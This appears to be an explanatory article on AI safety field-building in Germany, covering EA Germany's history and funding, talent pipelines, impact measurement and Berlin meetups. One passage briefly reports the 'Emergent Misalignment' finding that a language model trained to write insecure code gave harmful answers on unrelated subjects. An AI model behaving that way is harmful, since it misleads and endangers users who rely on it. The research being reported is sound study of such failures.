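# Berlin's AI safety community and field-building in Germany

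## What AI safety field-building is

AI safety is research, policy and organising meant to prevent severe harm from advanced AI systems. Field-building is work that increases the number and skill of the people in a field, rather than the field's own research or policy work. In Germany, volunteers, student groups and a few small organisations do this for AI safety by hosting meetups and coworking days in Berlin, running university reading groups, teaching introductory courses and helping people find jobs in the field.

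Much of this activity has ties to effective altruism (EA), a movement that uses evidence and reasoning to find the most effective ways to help others and counts AI risk among its main causes. EA groups also discuss global poverty and animal welfare, and people can work on AI safety without any interest in EA. But the movement supplies a good deal of the infrastructure, including the EA Forum, a discussion site where many organisers publish their plans and results.

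### What the work consists of

Outsiders tend to think of technical research first. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025), which came out of an international conference of AI scientists, divides this research into development (building trustworthy systems), assessment (evaluating their risks) and control (monitoring systems after release and intervening when something goes wrong). Testing whether a model will help someone break into a computer network, for example, is assessment.

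Other people in the field write and analyse rules for AI, explain the risks to the public, or keep organisations running. *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* (McAleese, 2025) estimates that the field had about 1,100 full-time equivalents, roughly 600 in technical work and 500 in everything else. McAleese got the technical figure by estimating the staff of each organisation he knew of, so it leaves out anyone who works elsewhere. The field was tiny compared with an industry or an academic discipline, though it has probably grown since.

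The EA Forum's topic page, *Building the field of AI safety*, defines field-building as work aimed at "growing, shaping or otherwise improving AI safety as an intellectual community". This covers conferences, jobs websites and grants. At the local level, the work includes booking a seminar room, choosing the readings and advising a physics student on which programme to apply for. Field-builders find their results hard to measure because the value of this work depends on what students do over the next few years.

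### From first contact to a job

Organisers often describe the route into the field as a pipeline. Ross (2026) maps it in detail in *A complete overview of our AI safety talent pipelines* and marks where he thinks people drop out, though he concedes that some of these "leaks" are speculation. A simplified version has five stages: first contact, introductory course, supervised project, fellowship and job.

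People can first encounter AI safety through a video, a blog, a protest, a friend, or a local or university group. The main such group in Berlin is AI Safety Berlin, the network that organizes the city's meetups and coworking days. Ross's main worry about this stage is that people become interested but never learn where to go next.

Introductory courses usually run part-time for a few weeks and combine set readings with group discussion. BlueDot Impact, a non-profit that teaches online, is the best-known provider. AI Safety Collab is an introductory course that began in Germany and later took participants worldwide.

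In a supervised project, a newcomer tries AI safety work for a few months under someone more experienced, usually alongside a degree or a job. International programmes such as SPAR and AI Safety Camp offer these projects. Both have run remotely, so a participant can stay in Germany. The projects do not have to be research. *AI Safety's Talent Pipeline is Over-optimised for Researchers* (2025), an EA Forum post with its discussion, includes the suggestion that junior people who do not want to be researchers should take an introductory course and then do a part-time non-research project.

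A fellowship is a fixed-term, usually paid and mentored research programme that often precedes a first job in the field. Specialist non-profits run most of them. MATS, which pairs fellows with established researchers, is among the most prestigious, and the Talos Fellowship prepares people for work on European AI policy. Applicants from Germany compete for these places with everyone else. Ross advises people with no other experience to try BlueDot, SPAR or the technical bootcamp ARENA first, because they would have little chance of getting into MATS.

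Jobs come from research non-profits, AI companies, government institutes and think tanks. EA Germany, the registered non-profit that supports EA groups and careers in the country, helps people at this stage. MATS interviewed 23 hiring managers, research leads and funders in late 2025 and found hiring so selective that it kept promising candidates out. In *Talent Constraints in AI Safety*, Żurek (2026) reviewed about three years of posts and documents on the subject and reached a compatible conclusion. She found that the field has strong programmes for young technical researchers but lacks senior people who could mentor them, and that its routes into policy are less robust. She also estimated that between 2,000 and 2,500 fellows would finish research programmes in 2026, about twice McAleese's figure for everyone working in the field a year earlier. Some people will be counted twice and some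 will go back to a PhD, but it is hard to see how the rest could all find jobs.

Real careers are less orderly than the five stages. One commenter under Ross's post, a mid-career grantmaker, first got serious about AI safety after seeing a job advertisement from Coefficient Giving, the field's largest philanthropic funder. A former classmate who worked there encouraged the application and sent links to career-advice organisations. The commenter started reading through them only after the application failed, and took the introductory course later still. *Where do AI Safety Fellows go?* (Clay, 2026) found something similar among 647 people from nine fellowships. Only 12.4 per cent had done another fellowship before, and 11.1 per cent did another afterwards, although all nine were meant to lead more or less directly to a job. Clay used LinkedIn profiles, where people tend to leave out their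 less prestigious programmes, so the share who came through earlier stages is probably higher than these figures suggest.

### Why the Bay Area and London

Most of the later stages happen in a few cities. *There should be more AI safety hubs* (2026), a post on the discussion site LessWrong, names San Francisco, Berkeley, London, Oxford and Washington as the cities where most of the field's talent works, with "honorable mentions" for Boston, Toronto, New York, Singapore and Cambridge. No German city is in either group. The list is one author's judgement, not a count of organisations, though few people in the field would be surprised by it.

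The location of the AI industry explains much of the pattern. Site Selection's *Bay Area Bonanza* used PitchBook data to sort the 500 highest-valued AI companies by city. San Francisco had 70, and together with Palo Alto, Mountain View, San Jose and Santa Clara it had 122, almost a quarter. London had 19, the most of any European city near the top of the ranking. Very few of these companies do safety work, but OpenAI and Anthropic have their headquarters in San Francisco and Google DeepMind is based in London. People who want to study the most advanced models, or to influence the companies that make them, have good reason to live nearby. The British government's AI Security Institute is another large employer in London.

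New York and Beijing both have more of those 500 companies than London does, so the industry cannot be the whole explanation. Another reason is probably where mentors live. If the field lacks senior researchers, a fellowship does best to locate where they already live, and its fellows then make contacts and look for work in that city. Shared offices strengthen the effect. The LessWrong post mentions Constellation in Berkeley, Mox in San Francisco and LISA in London, and Ross lists conversations in coworking spaces among the things that help people choose a job. Newcomers in Berlin have fewer such conversations available to them.

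Germany has plenty of potential recruits for AI safety. In *Safe AI Germany (SAIGE)*, the national field-building organisation SAIGE, which started in January 2026, points to the country's unusually high share of science and engineering graduates. It claims that virtually none of the best of them go into AI safety.

### How field-builders measure success

Suppose 100 people apply for a course and 50 finish it. Five of the 50 later move into AI safety work, and three of those five would have done so anyway. The organisers could truthfully report any of these numbers.

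Applications and attendance are the easiest things to count, but they mostly reflect publicity and interest. Attendance totals for a monthly meetup also depend on whether regulars are counted once or at every event. Organisers still need these figures for practical decisions, such as whether to book a bigger room.

A course's completion rate depends on whether it is calculated from the number of applicants or the number admitted. If 100 people apply, 60 are admitted and 50 finish, the rate is 50 per cent of applicants but 83 per cent of those admitted. Stricter selection can also raise the rate without any change to the teaching, because it favours people who would have read the material on their own.

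Career change is closer to what funders care about, but unclear definitions and missing survey responses can distort the figures. If 20 of the 50 finishers reply to a follow-up survey and all five career changers are among them, the success rate among respondents is 25 per cent, while the true rate is 10 per cent. This is plausible because people with good news like to share it. Thomas-Walters (2026), in *Do AI safety talent programmes work?*, examined what 17 programmes publish about their results and found that only two gave the response rate of the survey behind their claims. BlueDot Impact advertised that a quarter of its graduates "land impactful roles within six months" without defining such a role or saying how many graduates it had counted. Outside estimates can have the same problem. Clay's preliminary figure was that about 80 per cent of fellowship alumni still worked in AI safety,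 but when a reader asked how he had decided who qualified, he replied that he had no formal definition and had been "eyeballing it a bit". He asks readers to treat the number as only a rough indication.

A programme's counterfactual effect is the difference between what its participants did and what they would have done without it. In the invented course, it is two people, or 4 per cent of finishers. Leaving out the three who needed no help makes the cost per career change two and a half times as high, whatever the course cost. But nobody can tell which three they were. Thomas-Walters quotes Jamie Bernardi, who used to run BlueDot's main course, as saying that people take such a course "because they're already interested in the topic". MATS asks its alumni directly, and 30 per cent of them said they would have taken part without a stipend. Thomas-Walters suspects that people this determined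 would often have found another way into the field. She also asks whether the employer would otherwise have hired an equally good candidate, in which case the programme has changed who works in the field without making it larger.

A strict count can also understate a course's effect. The three who would have changed career anyway might have taken a year longer without the course, and saving them that year is useful. Ryan Kidd of MATS made this argument in reply to Thomas-Walters, saying that the programme mainly aims to get strong people into the field quickly, whether or not they would have arrived eventually. In an older MATS survey, 10 per cent of alumni said that the programme had brought a publication forward by more than six months, and another 14 per cent said by one to six months. These figures are participants' own guesses about what would have happened without the programme.

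Thomas-Walters proposes getting better evidence by comparing applicants who just cleared a programme's admission threshold with applicants who just missed it. Small differences in score near the threshold are mostly noise, so the two groups should be about equally able and equally keen. If clearly more of the admitted group work full-time on AI safety eighteen months later, the programme is the likely reason. Most programmes already have the scores, and LinkedIn shows many of the outcomes, although the organisers would have to settle the privacy questions first. The main obstacle is that a single programme with a dozen or even 60 places per round has too few applicants near the threshold, so several programmes would have to pool their data. Open meetups could not use the method because they turn nobody away.

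None of the 17 programmes had published a comparison of this kind, or results from any other comparison group. The closest example Thomas-Walters found was a 2024 study by Fodor and Tidmarsh, who surveyed both people who had attended EAGx conferences (regional EA events) and people who had not.

### Who wrote the sources

Nearly everything written about AI safety field-building comes from the people who do it. Event pages show that a meetup was planned, and on what topic, but seldom how many people came. Organisers' reports contain the most numbers, but the organisers chose which ones to include. Grant applications can be more specific about budgets and targets, but they are written to get money. Forum posts range from course announcements to personal reflections, and the comments are sometimes as useful as the post, as with the one in which Clay made his admission about his 80 per cent.

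A figure's reliability depends partly on the type of document it appears in. LASR Labs, a research fellowship, claimed that 90 per cent of its alumni had gone on to work in AI safety or security, but Thomas-Walters found this claim only in recruitment posts. Talos gave a rate of 70 per cent (58 of 83 people) in an appeal for donations. Programmes that published full reports, such as MATS and ARENA, tended to give lower figures and state their limitations.

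Independent evaluation is rare. Of the 17 programmes, only AI Safety Camp had commissioned an outside assessment and published it in full. Holton (2024), in *Impact Assessment of AI Safety Camp (Arb Research)*, warned that participants who seemed to have leapt into the field may not have needed the camp to do so. Such impact estimates also depend heavily on their assumptions. One calculation in the discussion below the assessment is based on a cost of $30,000 per new researcher and ten years of useful work from each, which gives 333 researcher-years per million dollars. Assuming five years instead would halve the result.

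Kidd doubts that outside evaluators would necessarily do better than funders. He says that Coefficient Giving has investigated MATS in detail several times, and that judging such a programme takes expert knowledge of AI safety that few professional evaluators have. He may be right, but Coefficient Giving has not published the investigations, so nobody else can check them.

Thomas-Walters's sample does not include AI Safety Collab, SAIGE or any German local group, so it does not show whether anyone has evaluated them independently. Such an evaluation would be surprising, since programmes with budgets in the millions have not published an outside assessment.

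## Effective altruism groups in Germany

For most of the past decade, people in Germany who worried about AI and wanted to meet others who did probably started with an EA group. EA Berlin was active by 2016, but AI Safety Berlin has existed under that name only since early 2025. Before then, AI safety was one of several subjects at EA events. EA Berlin's organisers announced a Berlin AI Safety Meetup in November 2024 through their shared forum account, eaberlin, within weeks of a charity's Christmas party and a networking evening for entrepreneurs.

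### From a Berlin conference to a national organisation

The Effective Altruism Foundation, which later concentrated on research, coordinated the early German groups. It also ran a one-day conference in October 2016. The foundation's *Effective Altruism Global X Berlin 2016* lists the topics as development aid, animal advocacy, career choice and "emerging technologies", which presumably included AI.

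Around 2018 the Foundation stopped supporting local groups. Volunteers founded a replacement, the Netzwerk für Effektiven Altruismus Deutschland (NEAD), at a retreat in Cologne on 5 October 2019. NEAD's *Announcing the launch of the German Effective Altruism Network* lists a team of nine, including a paediatrician, an astrophysics student and a phone developer. Only Manuel Allgaier worked full-time on community building. He had a grant from the Centre for Effective Altruism (CEA), the international organisation that runs EA conferences and funds national and local groups.

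Allgaier directed EA Berlin from 2019 to 2021 and EA Germany from 2021 to 2022, then took a career break, partly to explore AI safety. He has since estimated that the community he served in those years had about 500 active people. EA Germany later counted more than 300 people regularly active in local groups. That count leaves out people who belong to no local group, as more than 120 German respondents to the 2022 EA survey did, so the lower figure doesn't show that the community shrank. In that survey, Germany had the third-largest national community in the world, with as many respondents as the Netherlands, Switzerland, France and Norway combined.

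Patrick Gruban became co-director of EA Germany in November 2022, alongside Sarah Tegeler, and they planned to expand quickly. That same month the cryptocurrency exchange FTX collapsed, which ended a major source of EA funding. Gruban wrote in *Reflections on Two Years at EA Germany* that "the dream of expanding the team disappeared". The organisation still grew for a while, reaching five employees (four full-time equivalents) in 2023, but by late 2024 it had four employees (2.7 full-time equivalents).

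EA Berlin used to have a paid director but no longer does. Its *Effective Altruism Berlin* describes the group as entirely volunteer-run, with events on at least one evening in most weeks.

### The EAGxBerlin conferences

CEA gives EAGx conferences money and an app for arranging meetings, while local organisers choose the speakers and attendees. EAGxBerlin had 300 participants in 2016, according to the Effective Altruism Foundation's *Save the date*, and the Foundation held another in October 2017. After a five-year break, the conference returned in September 2022 with 900 participants by EA Berlin's count, the highest figure on record. About 500 people came in 2024, and more than 500 had registered for the October 2025 conference shortly before applications closed. The organisers expect more than 600 at *EAGxBerlin 2026*, from 13 to 15 November.

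CEA says its conferences cost $500 to $2,000 per participant, with EAGx events towards the lower end. Even at $500 per person, a 500-person conference would cost $250,000, more than half of what EA Germany spent on all its core activities in 2024.

For someone considering AI safety, the main benefit is probably the one-to-one meetings. A software developer who attended in 2024 told EA Germany that technical AI safety research had interested them but felt "very daunting", and that they had asked people in the field for advice and now planned to try to get into it. EA Germany picked this testimonial for its annual report, and it describes an intention rather than a career change. Still, it's hard to think of another event in Germany where a newcomer could meet so many people from the field in one weekend.

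### Why most groups mix students and residents

EA Germany counted 27 active local groups in 2023 and 29 in 2024, each with between five and 50 active members. The largest were in Berlin, Munich and Aachen. The groups had just over 300 regular participants in total, or about ten per group, so creating a separate student group would leave most towns with two groups of about five. EA Germany says that most groups therefore serve as both university and city groups, although those that advertise for new members usually target students.

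According to *An EA's guide to Berlin*, the city's effective altruism group has a much broader membership than most other German groups, which centre on universities, and includes professionals in AI governance and technical AI safety. Some organisers set up a separate group for Berlin students but gave up after two years. Their post-mortem, *EA Berlin University Group*, puts typical attendance at three to six people, including two or three organisers. Newcomers saw a nearly empty room, and most came only once.

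The organisers blamed the city for some of this. Students live all over Berlin, commute for 30 to 60 minutes and have plenty of other things to do in the evening. They also don't seem to be in the habit of joining student societies. The organisers found very few student-run interest groups at Humboldt University's information fairs, and only about 5 to 7 per cent of the students who showed interest there later came to the introductory talk. Their most successful activity was running EA Germany's introductory course, which was open to everyone and drew a high proportion of non-students.

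The mix of city and university groups has caused a practical problem. In 2025 EA Germany handed most of its support for local groups to CEA, whose mentoring programme for organisers focuses on university groups. When a reader pointed this out, EA Germany replied that CEA had run one trial with city groups and that EA Germany would keep taking calls from any group that wasn't eligible.

### What EA Germany offers a newcomer

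EA Germany's services are for people interested in any EA cause, and its figures do not separate AI safety from other causes. The simplest service is a free 30-minute career conversation. EA Germany (2025) reported 99 applications and 77 conversations in 2024, but concluded that it could not help some applicants effectively.

People who want more structure can take an introductory EA course or a career planning programme, in which participants work through their options together. In the summer rounds, the introductory course had 40 to 45 applications and 22 successful participants, and the career programme had about 50 applications and 23 successful participants (Tegeler and Gruban, 2024, *EA Germany's 2024 report, 2025 strategy and funding*). Roughly half of the applicants to each finished, but the report doesn't separate those EA Germany turned away from those who dropped out. More people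 dropped out of a later round of the career programme, and EA Germany decided to raise the programme's admission criteria and open it to anyone in a European time zone.

EA Germany also refers people to jobs and fellowships. Between January and November 2024, it sent more than 100 openings to 320 people it thought might be suitable, and it suggested candidates to hiring organisations. Too few recipients reported back for EA Germany to tell whether the messages had any effect, so it began automatically asking each recipient whether they had applied.

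In EA Germany's report on 2023, one participant described using several of these services together. The introductory course led them to think seriously about AI governance for the first time, and at a retreat that January they met people who worked in it. They then got more introductions through EA Germany's online chat and arranged meetings at EAGxBerlin. At that point they were still weighing AI governance against climate work and EA organising, so an EA group may well guide someone interested in AI towards another cause.

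Group leaders had their own retreats twice a year, with about 25 participants at each in 2024. EA Germany also opened the March 2025 retreat to AI safety organisers, so someone running an AI safety reading group could get training in recruitment and planning without running an EA group. The Berlin student organisers found these retreats motivating and more focused than CEA's online mentoring, although much of the advice was geared to small university towns.

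The retreats ended soon afterwards. The last one had only about 20 applications and 16 participants, most of them already experienced, and attendance at the monthly organisers' call had fallen from around 15 to fewer than ten. EA Germany now sends promising organisers to CEA's international retreat, where it expects them to meet more ambitious people. That may be true, but the people they meet there are less likely to live in Germany.

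Some of the most direct help for AI safety has been administrative. EA Germany holds grant money for projects without their own legal entity, including the German branch of ML4Good, which runs AI safety bootcamps. It also formally employs people who live on research grants, including one who left his job to work on AI alignment.

### The turn towards AI safety

EA Germany made its most ambitious plans for AI safety at the end of 2023. It observed that many members of the German EA community already worked in the field or were doing related PhDs, but that nobody was guiding new people into it. It proposed to provide this guidance in 2024 under an AI safety label, without the EA brand.

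For its professional outreach, EA Germany planned to look for information security experts, machine learning PhD students and senior corporate employees whom AI safety organisations might hire directly. A German-language website would offer translated introductions to AI safety and a newsletter, and EA Germany would count the website as a success if it brought in five promising people. The plan also included an AI safety course near major universities, with a target of 15 people completing it, and at least one event or retreat for 20 or more. A separate policy course would last four to six weeks, with a target of five participants likely to move into policy work.

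EA Germany chose this combination because it thought very powerful AI might plausibly arrive within a few years or later, and it decided to spend money on both possibilities. If such AI was only a few years away, the field needed experienced people immediately, and an organisation that mainly taught students would be too slow. If it was further off, students had time to become researchers. EA Germany thought it could add most by focusing on careers, since another German charity, Effektiv Spenden, already covered donations.

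Very little of this happened. In their summary of 2024, Tegeler and Gruban wrote that EA Germany had tested several new programmes, "especially in the area of global catastrophic risks", but that they had not found "a good fit" for the outreach, the website and newsletter, the course or the events, and had started no specific project from any of them. They did not start the policy course either. EA Germany seems to have tested these ideas only on paper, and there are no participants or results to compare with the targets.

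They did not explain what a good fit would have been, though they offered their assessments to anyone who wanted to take over a project. Limited staffing was probably a large part of the reason. The communications manager was on sick leave all year, Gruban cut his hours in August, and the remaining staff also tried online events, Google advertising, volunteer roles and media outreach. Tegeler and Gruban admitted that they had taken on too many projects at once. Since nobody ran the AI safety course or contacted the professionals, the episode shows little about whether there was demand for either in Germany.

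Gruban left at the end of 2024 to work for Successif, which advises professionals on careers in AI risk. He had come to think he had focused too much on proving EA Germany's value within the country, when he should have asked what could grow internationally or where he personally could do the most good. This is a serious objection to any national field-building organisation, because a good online course or careers adviser can serve people in many countries. A German organisation therefore has to offer something that depends on being in Germany.

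In its strategy for 2025, EA Germany planned to approach holders of scholarships from the *Begabtenförderwerke*, the foundations that support gifted students in Germany. International organisations struggle to reach this group, but EA Germany had contacts in it. Volunteers had previously organised weekend seminars through the largest of these foundations, and data from programmes outside EA Germany suggested that people with certain achievements were several times more likely than others to change their career plans. EA Germany planned a weekend seminar to see if it could repeat this result. It also needed a new source of recruits, because applications to its introductory courses had fallen over the previous year.

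The weekend seminar was to cover the main EA causes, and none of the programmes in the strategy was specifically for AI safety. EA Germany also wanted its publicity to show more of the movement's range of causes. A scholarship holder might still move into AI safety through the seminar, but the strategy no longer included the separately branded work planned for 2024.

EA Germany does not seem to have published a report on 2025 or said whether the seminar worked. The clearest indication of its current plans is *Meet EA Germany's new director Niels Doehring*, an invitation to a talk by Doehring and Milli. Doehring, a former neuroscientist who organised EAGxBerlin 2025, has taken over from Tegeler and moved to Berlin. He intends to hold more in-person events there, which would bring EA Germany's work closer to what EA Berlin's volunteers already do.

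### Who pays

EA Germany spent about €360,000 on its core activities in 2024, excluding EAGxBerlin and the money it handles for other people's projects. Its main sources of funding were CEA's grants for community builders and a grant from Open Philanthropy, now Coefficient Giving. The Open Philanthropy grant came through Effektiv Spenden from a budget for global health and wellbeing, not from the part of the organisation that funds AI safety. The global health and wellbeing budget also paid for the communications manager EA Germany hired in 2025.

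CEA cut its 2024 grant to EA Germany by 40 per cent from the year before. EA Germany reduced its costs and appealed for donations. When it published its report on 2023, it had raised €59,000 and still needed €37,000. Individual donors later covered the rest, which implies total donations of about €96,000.

A year later, EA Germany again faced a possible funding shortfall. CEA would not decide on most of EA Germany's 2025 funding until February, and a reduced grant would leave a gap of up to €74,000, about a fifth of the previous year's core spending. Without any renewal, EA Germany did not have the reserves to continue beyond the end of February. Neither organisation seems to have announced the decision. EA Germany evidently found enough money, since it published a full programme of activities that April and ran its conference in October, but it is unclear whether CEA renewed the whole grant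 or donors again made up the difference.

Allgaier has described the same dependence from his time as director. CEA approved every application he made between 2019 and 2022, and he praised its grant manager. But he found it challenging that an organisation serving about 500 people relied on one foundation, whose constraints might differ from the organisation's. He wrote that even a great grantmaker could not replace a variety of funders.

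His example was admission to events. In at least one case, he thought, an American EA organiser had rejected someone the average German organiser would have accepted. He thought German organisers could cooperate with CEA and still make their own decisions in such cases, though that is easier for an evening meetup than for a conference CEA funds.

### Should AI safety groups be separate?

Organisers disagree about how closely AI safety groups should stay tied to EA. One argument for distance is that the association keeps some people away. Gergő (2025), in *AIS Berlin, events, opportunities and the flipped gameboard*, a newsletter for AI safety organisers, wrote that people interested in AI safety but not in EA often think EA conferences are not for them, which he had seen several times. The Berlin student organisers had a related problem because a fairly large share of the people who joined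 their group had already heard of EA. A machine learning engineer who has no interest in EA, or knows it mainly from the FTX scandal, might come to an evening on AI safety but ignore the same evening if it were advertised as an EA event.

Independence from EA also matters to the organisers of AI safety groups. Allgaier has advised anyone who uses the EA name for public outreach to tell CEA or a paid local organiser first, since a clumsy project could damage the reputation of others. This is sensible for an EA group, but an AI safety group can avoid this step by using its own name. It can also spend every meeting on AI, while an EA group has to make time for people who came to discuss animal welfare.

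Gergő still wanted AI safety organisers to tell their members that they could attend EA events without being interested in EA, as he did himself to meet other people in AI safety. The conference has a venue, a budget and several hundred guests, and a new AI safety group would take years to build anything similar. Funding for EA and AI safety also overlaps. Good Ventures, a foundation that funds grants recommended by Open Philanthropy, lists up to $109,000 for the lease of an EA coworking office in Berlin, under a programme to build capacity for work on global catastrophic risks.

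Splitting off can also leave a group too small to survive. The Berlin student group had to find members and define its organisers' roles from scratch, in a city that already had an active EA community, and it never gained the core of regulars that makes newcomers want to return. An AI safety group may do better because it has a clearer subject and can attract professionals as well as students. In a smaller town, though, the same few people would probably have to run both the AI safety group and the EA group.

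German effective altruism (EA) organisers have mostly run AI safety work with the same people under a different name. When AI Safety Berlin launched in early 2025, its organisers had no funding and worked on it in a personal capacity. Its invitation *AI Safety Lunch, Coworking & Talk with Ben from ControlAI* describes the group as a network of Berliners in research, policy and field-building, and doesn't mention EA. One of the three organisers who signed the invitation is called Manuel, as is one of the two who signed EA Berlin's *How to fundraise € 110,000,000 for effective charities*, and they are very likely the same person. Munich's AI safety group, MAIA, also has its own name but is listed in the EA Forum's directory of groups.

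This arrangement is cheap and seems sensible. It is less clear whether it reaches a wider audience, because nobody appears to have counted how many attendees at these groups' events had no previous connection to EA.

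## Berlin's meetups, reading groups and coworking

In 2022 a few people in Berlin were trying to do AI alignment research together in their free time. Alignment research aims to make AI systems pursue the goals their developers intend. The group gave its size as about five in one announcement and about three in another. Once a month, they followed a session with an open meetup at Lei's Küche, near the EA coworking office tEAmwork. They mainly wanted to find out who else in the city was interested. One announcement drew six replies on the EA Forum, four of which were maybes.

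### tEAmwork and the Berlin Hub

Effektiv Spenden, the donations charity, opened the tEAmwork office in May 2021. Many people in Berlin's EA community worked remotely for organisations elsewhere or alone on their own projects, and the charity wanted to give them people to have lunch with. Effektiv Spenden's *Introducing TEAMWORK* put the running costs of the 200-square-metre office at about €3,500 a month. One reader in Neukölln was keen to work there but lived 45 minutes away by underground. The charity replied that a nice office in a really central location would cost at least three times as much.

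The office later became free to use. In *An invitation to the Berlin EA co-working space TEAMWORK* (2024), Effektiv Spenden offered up to 15 desks and a room for workshops and events. In *Teamwork*, Schulze asked donors for $45,000 for 2025, about half of the year's operating costs, and raised $1,868. The charity's other options were to pay from its own budget or start charging rent again. It had already extended the lease to 2027, and TEAMWORK was still taking applications in May 2026, so it evidently found a way to keep the office open. But TEAMWORK is primarily an EA office. Applicants have to describe their involvement with EA, and according to Schulze, the only other organisation based there divided its work between AI and climate policy.

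A more ambitious plan from the same period failed. In April 2022 two organisers announced the Berlin Hub, a converted hotel with 15 to 25 bedrooms for people working on humanity's long-term future, especially AI alignment. Guests would get free or cheap food and accommodation, and established researchers would mentor them. One private donor had provided €120,000 and another had loosely promised €40,000 a year.

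The organisers halted the project late that year. A fall in cryptocurrency prices had hit one of their donors, leaving enough money for only eight to ten bedrooms. After FTX collapsed, they also thought EA's remaining money should go to existing projects. Another group house, Aurea, had opened in the meantime. Its founders had tried a shared flat first and then expanded, while the Hub's organisers had spent months on legal structure, house culture and admissions without having any residents. They had also done much of their early planning at a similar house in England, so they knew too few people in Berlin when they started looking for a building. They advised others to find a core group of residents before looking for housing or money.

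EA Berlin held several meetups at Aurea, and the organisers estimated that about 35 people came to earlier ones. Aurea is two flats 200 metres apart in Friedrichshain, with rooms for €400 to €1,200 a month. Rent covers all costs, so Aurea doesn't depend on grants. Anyone who wants to stay long-term lives there for a month first, and then the residents decide by consensus whether they can stay. The residents describe themselves as founders, artists and students as well as researchers, so a newcomer to AI safety would find a sympathetic household there but not the mentoring the Hub had planned. It is unclear whether Aurea still runs both flats.

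### AI Safety Berlin and its money

EA Berlin also held occasional evenings on AI. At one, *AI Risk Scenario Roleplay*, each player took one of five roles and acted out a way AI might cause an existential catastrophe. About 70 people had already played it over two sessions at an EAGxBerlin conference.

AI Safety Berlin turned evenings like these into a regular programme in early 2025. Its unpaid organisers told Gergő at the time that they were open to funding but not actively looking for it yet. No funder seems to have announced a grant to the network since then. It has rented desks and bought coworking passes for other people, but it is unclear whether the money came from a grant, a sponsor or the organisers themselves.

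### An evening at a meetup

AI Safety Berlin's *AI Safety Meetup* in early 2025 had a schedule typical of the open evenings. Doors opened at 19:15 and the talk started at 19:45. The two organisers, Guy and Manuel, provided snacks and asked people to arrive either before the talk or at 20:30, after it ended. Arriving early is probably better for someone who knows nobody, because the hosts have time to introduce people and few conversations have started. A researcher who already knows the subject of the talk can skip it and arrive at 20:30.

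Markov, a Berlin-based researcher at the French Centre pour la Sécurité de l'IA (CeSIA), discussed recent developments in AI and AI safety and then took questions. A general talk like this helps newcomers work out which of the past few months' announcements matter and gives strangers something to talk about afterwards, but experienced people get less from it. Markov returned for the *Berlin AI Safety Meetup April 2025* with another introductory talk, on the main ways AI could cause harm: deliberate misuse, systems whose goals conflict with human values, and a gradual loss of human influence.

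Some talks are more specialised. At a meetup that AI Safety Berlin held with another Berlin group, Guy presented his work for the SL5 Task Force. SL5 stands for "Security Level 5", the think tank RAND's term for protection against the most capable attackers. The task force develops plans and prototypes for protecting future AI models from such attackers. Its members don't think there is time to wait until AI companies have a financial reason to do this themselves. At an event like this, the speaker can hear objections from people in neighbouring fields, and newcomers can get a concrete idea of what a job in AI safety can involve.

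For ten minutes after the talk, anyone could make an announcement or suggest a topic for discussion. That is enough time for about 20 people to speak for half a minute each. Someone with a vacancy or a project that needs a collaborator can tell the whole room at once. A newcomer can find out who works on what and say that they are looking for a first project, which is easier than raising it in separate conversations.

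The small-group conversations began at 20:40 and usually went on until at least 22:30, more than twice as long as the talk and questions together. Newcomers can ask people how they got their jobs and which courses were worth the time. Researchers can try out an unfinished idea, although at an open meetup they may spend much of the evening answering beginners' questions.

### Paper discussions and the governance meetup

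AI Safety Berlin's closest equivalent to a reading group seems to have been its March 2025 meetup, where the group discussed ongoing projects and recent research instead of hearing a talk. The discussion included *Emergent Misalignment*, which found that a language model trained to write insecure code then gave harmful answers on unrelated subjects. A single evening on a paper is good practice for someone who already reads research, but a beginner would get more from a standing group, in which the same people work through a series of texts and can admit when they didn't understand an earlier one.

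In spring 2025 or earlier, Allgaier and Hecker's *AI Governance Berlin* announced an invitation-only meetup for people working on AI policy. The two organisers had counted at least ten AI governance professionals in Berlin, plus more than 30 other people with relevant policy expertise and a good understanding of AI governance, and suspected that many of them didn't know about each other. The count presumably consists of people the organisers had met or heard of, so it may well be too low, and "good understanding" was their own judgement. Still, it appears to be the only published estimate of its kind for the city.

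The organisers invited only people who had spent more than 50 hours studying or working in AI governance and had a relevant background, such as a job in policy or research. A newcomer can reach 50 hours with an introductory course and some further reading, so the background requirement was probably harder to meet. Invitees included current and former staff and fellows of research organisations such as GovAI and Rethink Priorities, as well as people from the consultancy BCG and from Bitkom, the German digital industry association. Anyone who registered could see the guest list and suggest people the organisers had missed.

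The evening had no talk. Participants had half an hour to introduce themselves and say what they wanted to discuss, and the organisers suggested asking for career or strategy advice. They hoped for 12 to 20 people and had 11 on the guest list, which left nearly three minutes for each introduction, long enough to explain a problem at work and find out who else has had it. An open meetup of 40 people is too large for this, and the governance meetup can't help anyone who is just starting.

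### Two larger events

BlueDot Impact, an online course provider, ran its *AI Futures Forum* with AI Safety Berlin as a full-day version of the open meetups. The guest list had 76 names. The morning began with half an hour of very short talks, followed by an hour of group discussions on technical AI safety, governance and field-building. The afternoon was largely open, and the organisers offered to match people with similar interests for one-to-one conversations. Matching is especially useful for newcomers, who don't know whom to talk to and may be reluctant to interrupt a group.

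The largest of these events by far was AI Safety Berlin's *Getting European AI Right*, an evening held with the student-led Hertie AI Policy Initiative in summer 2026. It was about *Europe 2031*, a scenario by a group of AI researchers, think-tank staff and investors in which Europe loses so much economic and political weight that it can no longer defend its values or pay for its welfare systems. The scenario appeared in June 2026 and caused intense debate in European capitals, according to AIDAQ's *After Europe 2031* (2026), which announced a workshop on a follow-up strategy. Two of the scenario's authors, Philip Fox and Maximilian Negele, answered questions for 45 minutes. Participants then spent an hour and 45 minutes at tables with the authors and people who work in AI safety and policy.

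AI Safety Berlin listed 206 guests for the *Europe 2031* event, which shows that an AI event in Berlin can attract a crowd when it concerns a much-discussed publication. The guest count is weaker evidence of interest in AI safety careers, because *Europe 2031* is at least as much about European competitiveness and sovereignty as about dangerous AI systems, and the organisers invited founders and policy professionals in general.

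### Coworking days

People at a coworking day spend seven or eight hours in the same place, mostly doing their own work. AI Safety Berlin has used at least three venues.

At AI Safety Berlin's *AI Safety Lunch + Coworking @ Techspace*, in Kreuzberg, participants could accept a free day pass from the organisers or buy their own for €29.75, including tax. The organisers recommended booking low-numbered desks so that people from AI safety would sit together. With 15 guests, the passes would have cost the network about €446, or less if some people bought their own or came only for lunch.

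Machwerk is a coworking space for freelancers, startups and social entrepreneurs in the Alte Münze, a former mint in the city centre. AI Safety Berlin paid for participants' desks at its *AI Safety Lunch + Coworking @ Machwerk*. Lunch at a nearby canteen cost participants about €10. People could come just for lunch, which suited those with jobs elsewhere. AI Safety Berlin also told regulars about Machwerk memberships, for which discounts and sponsorships were available.

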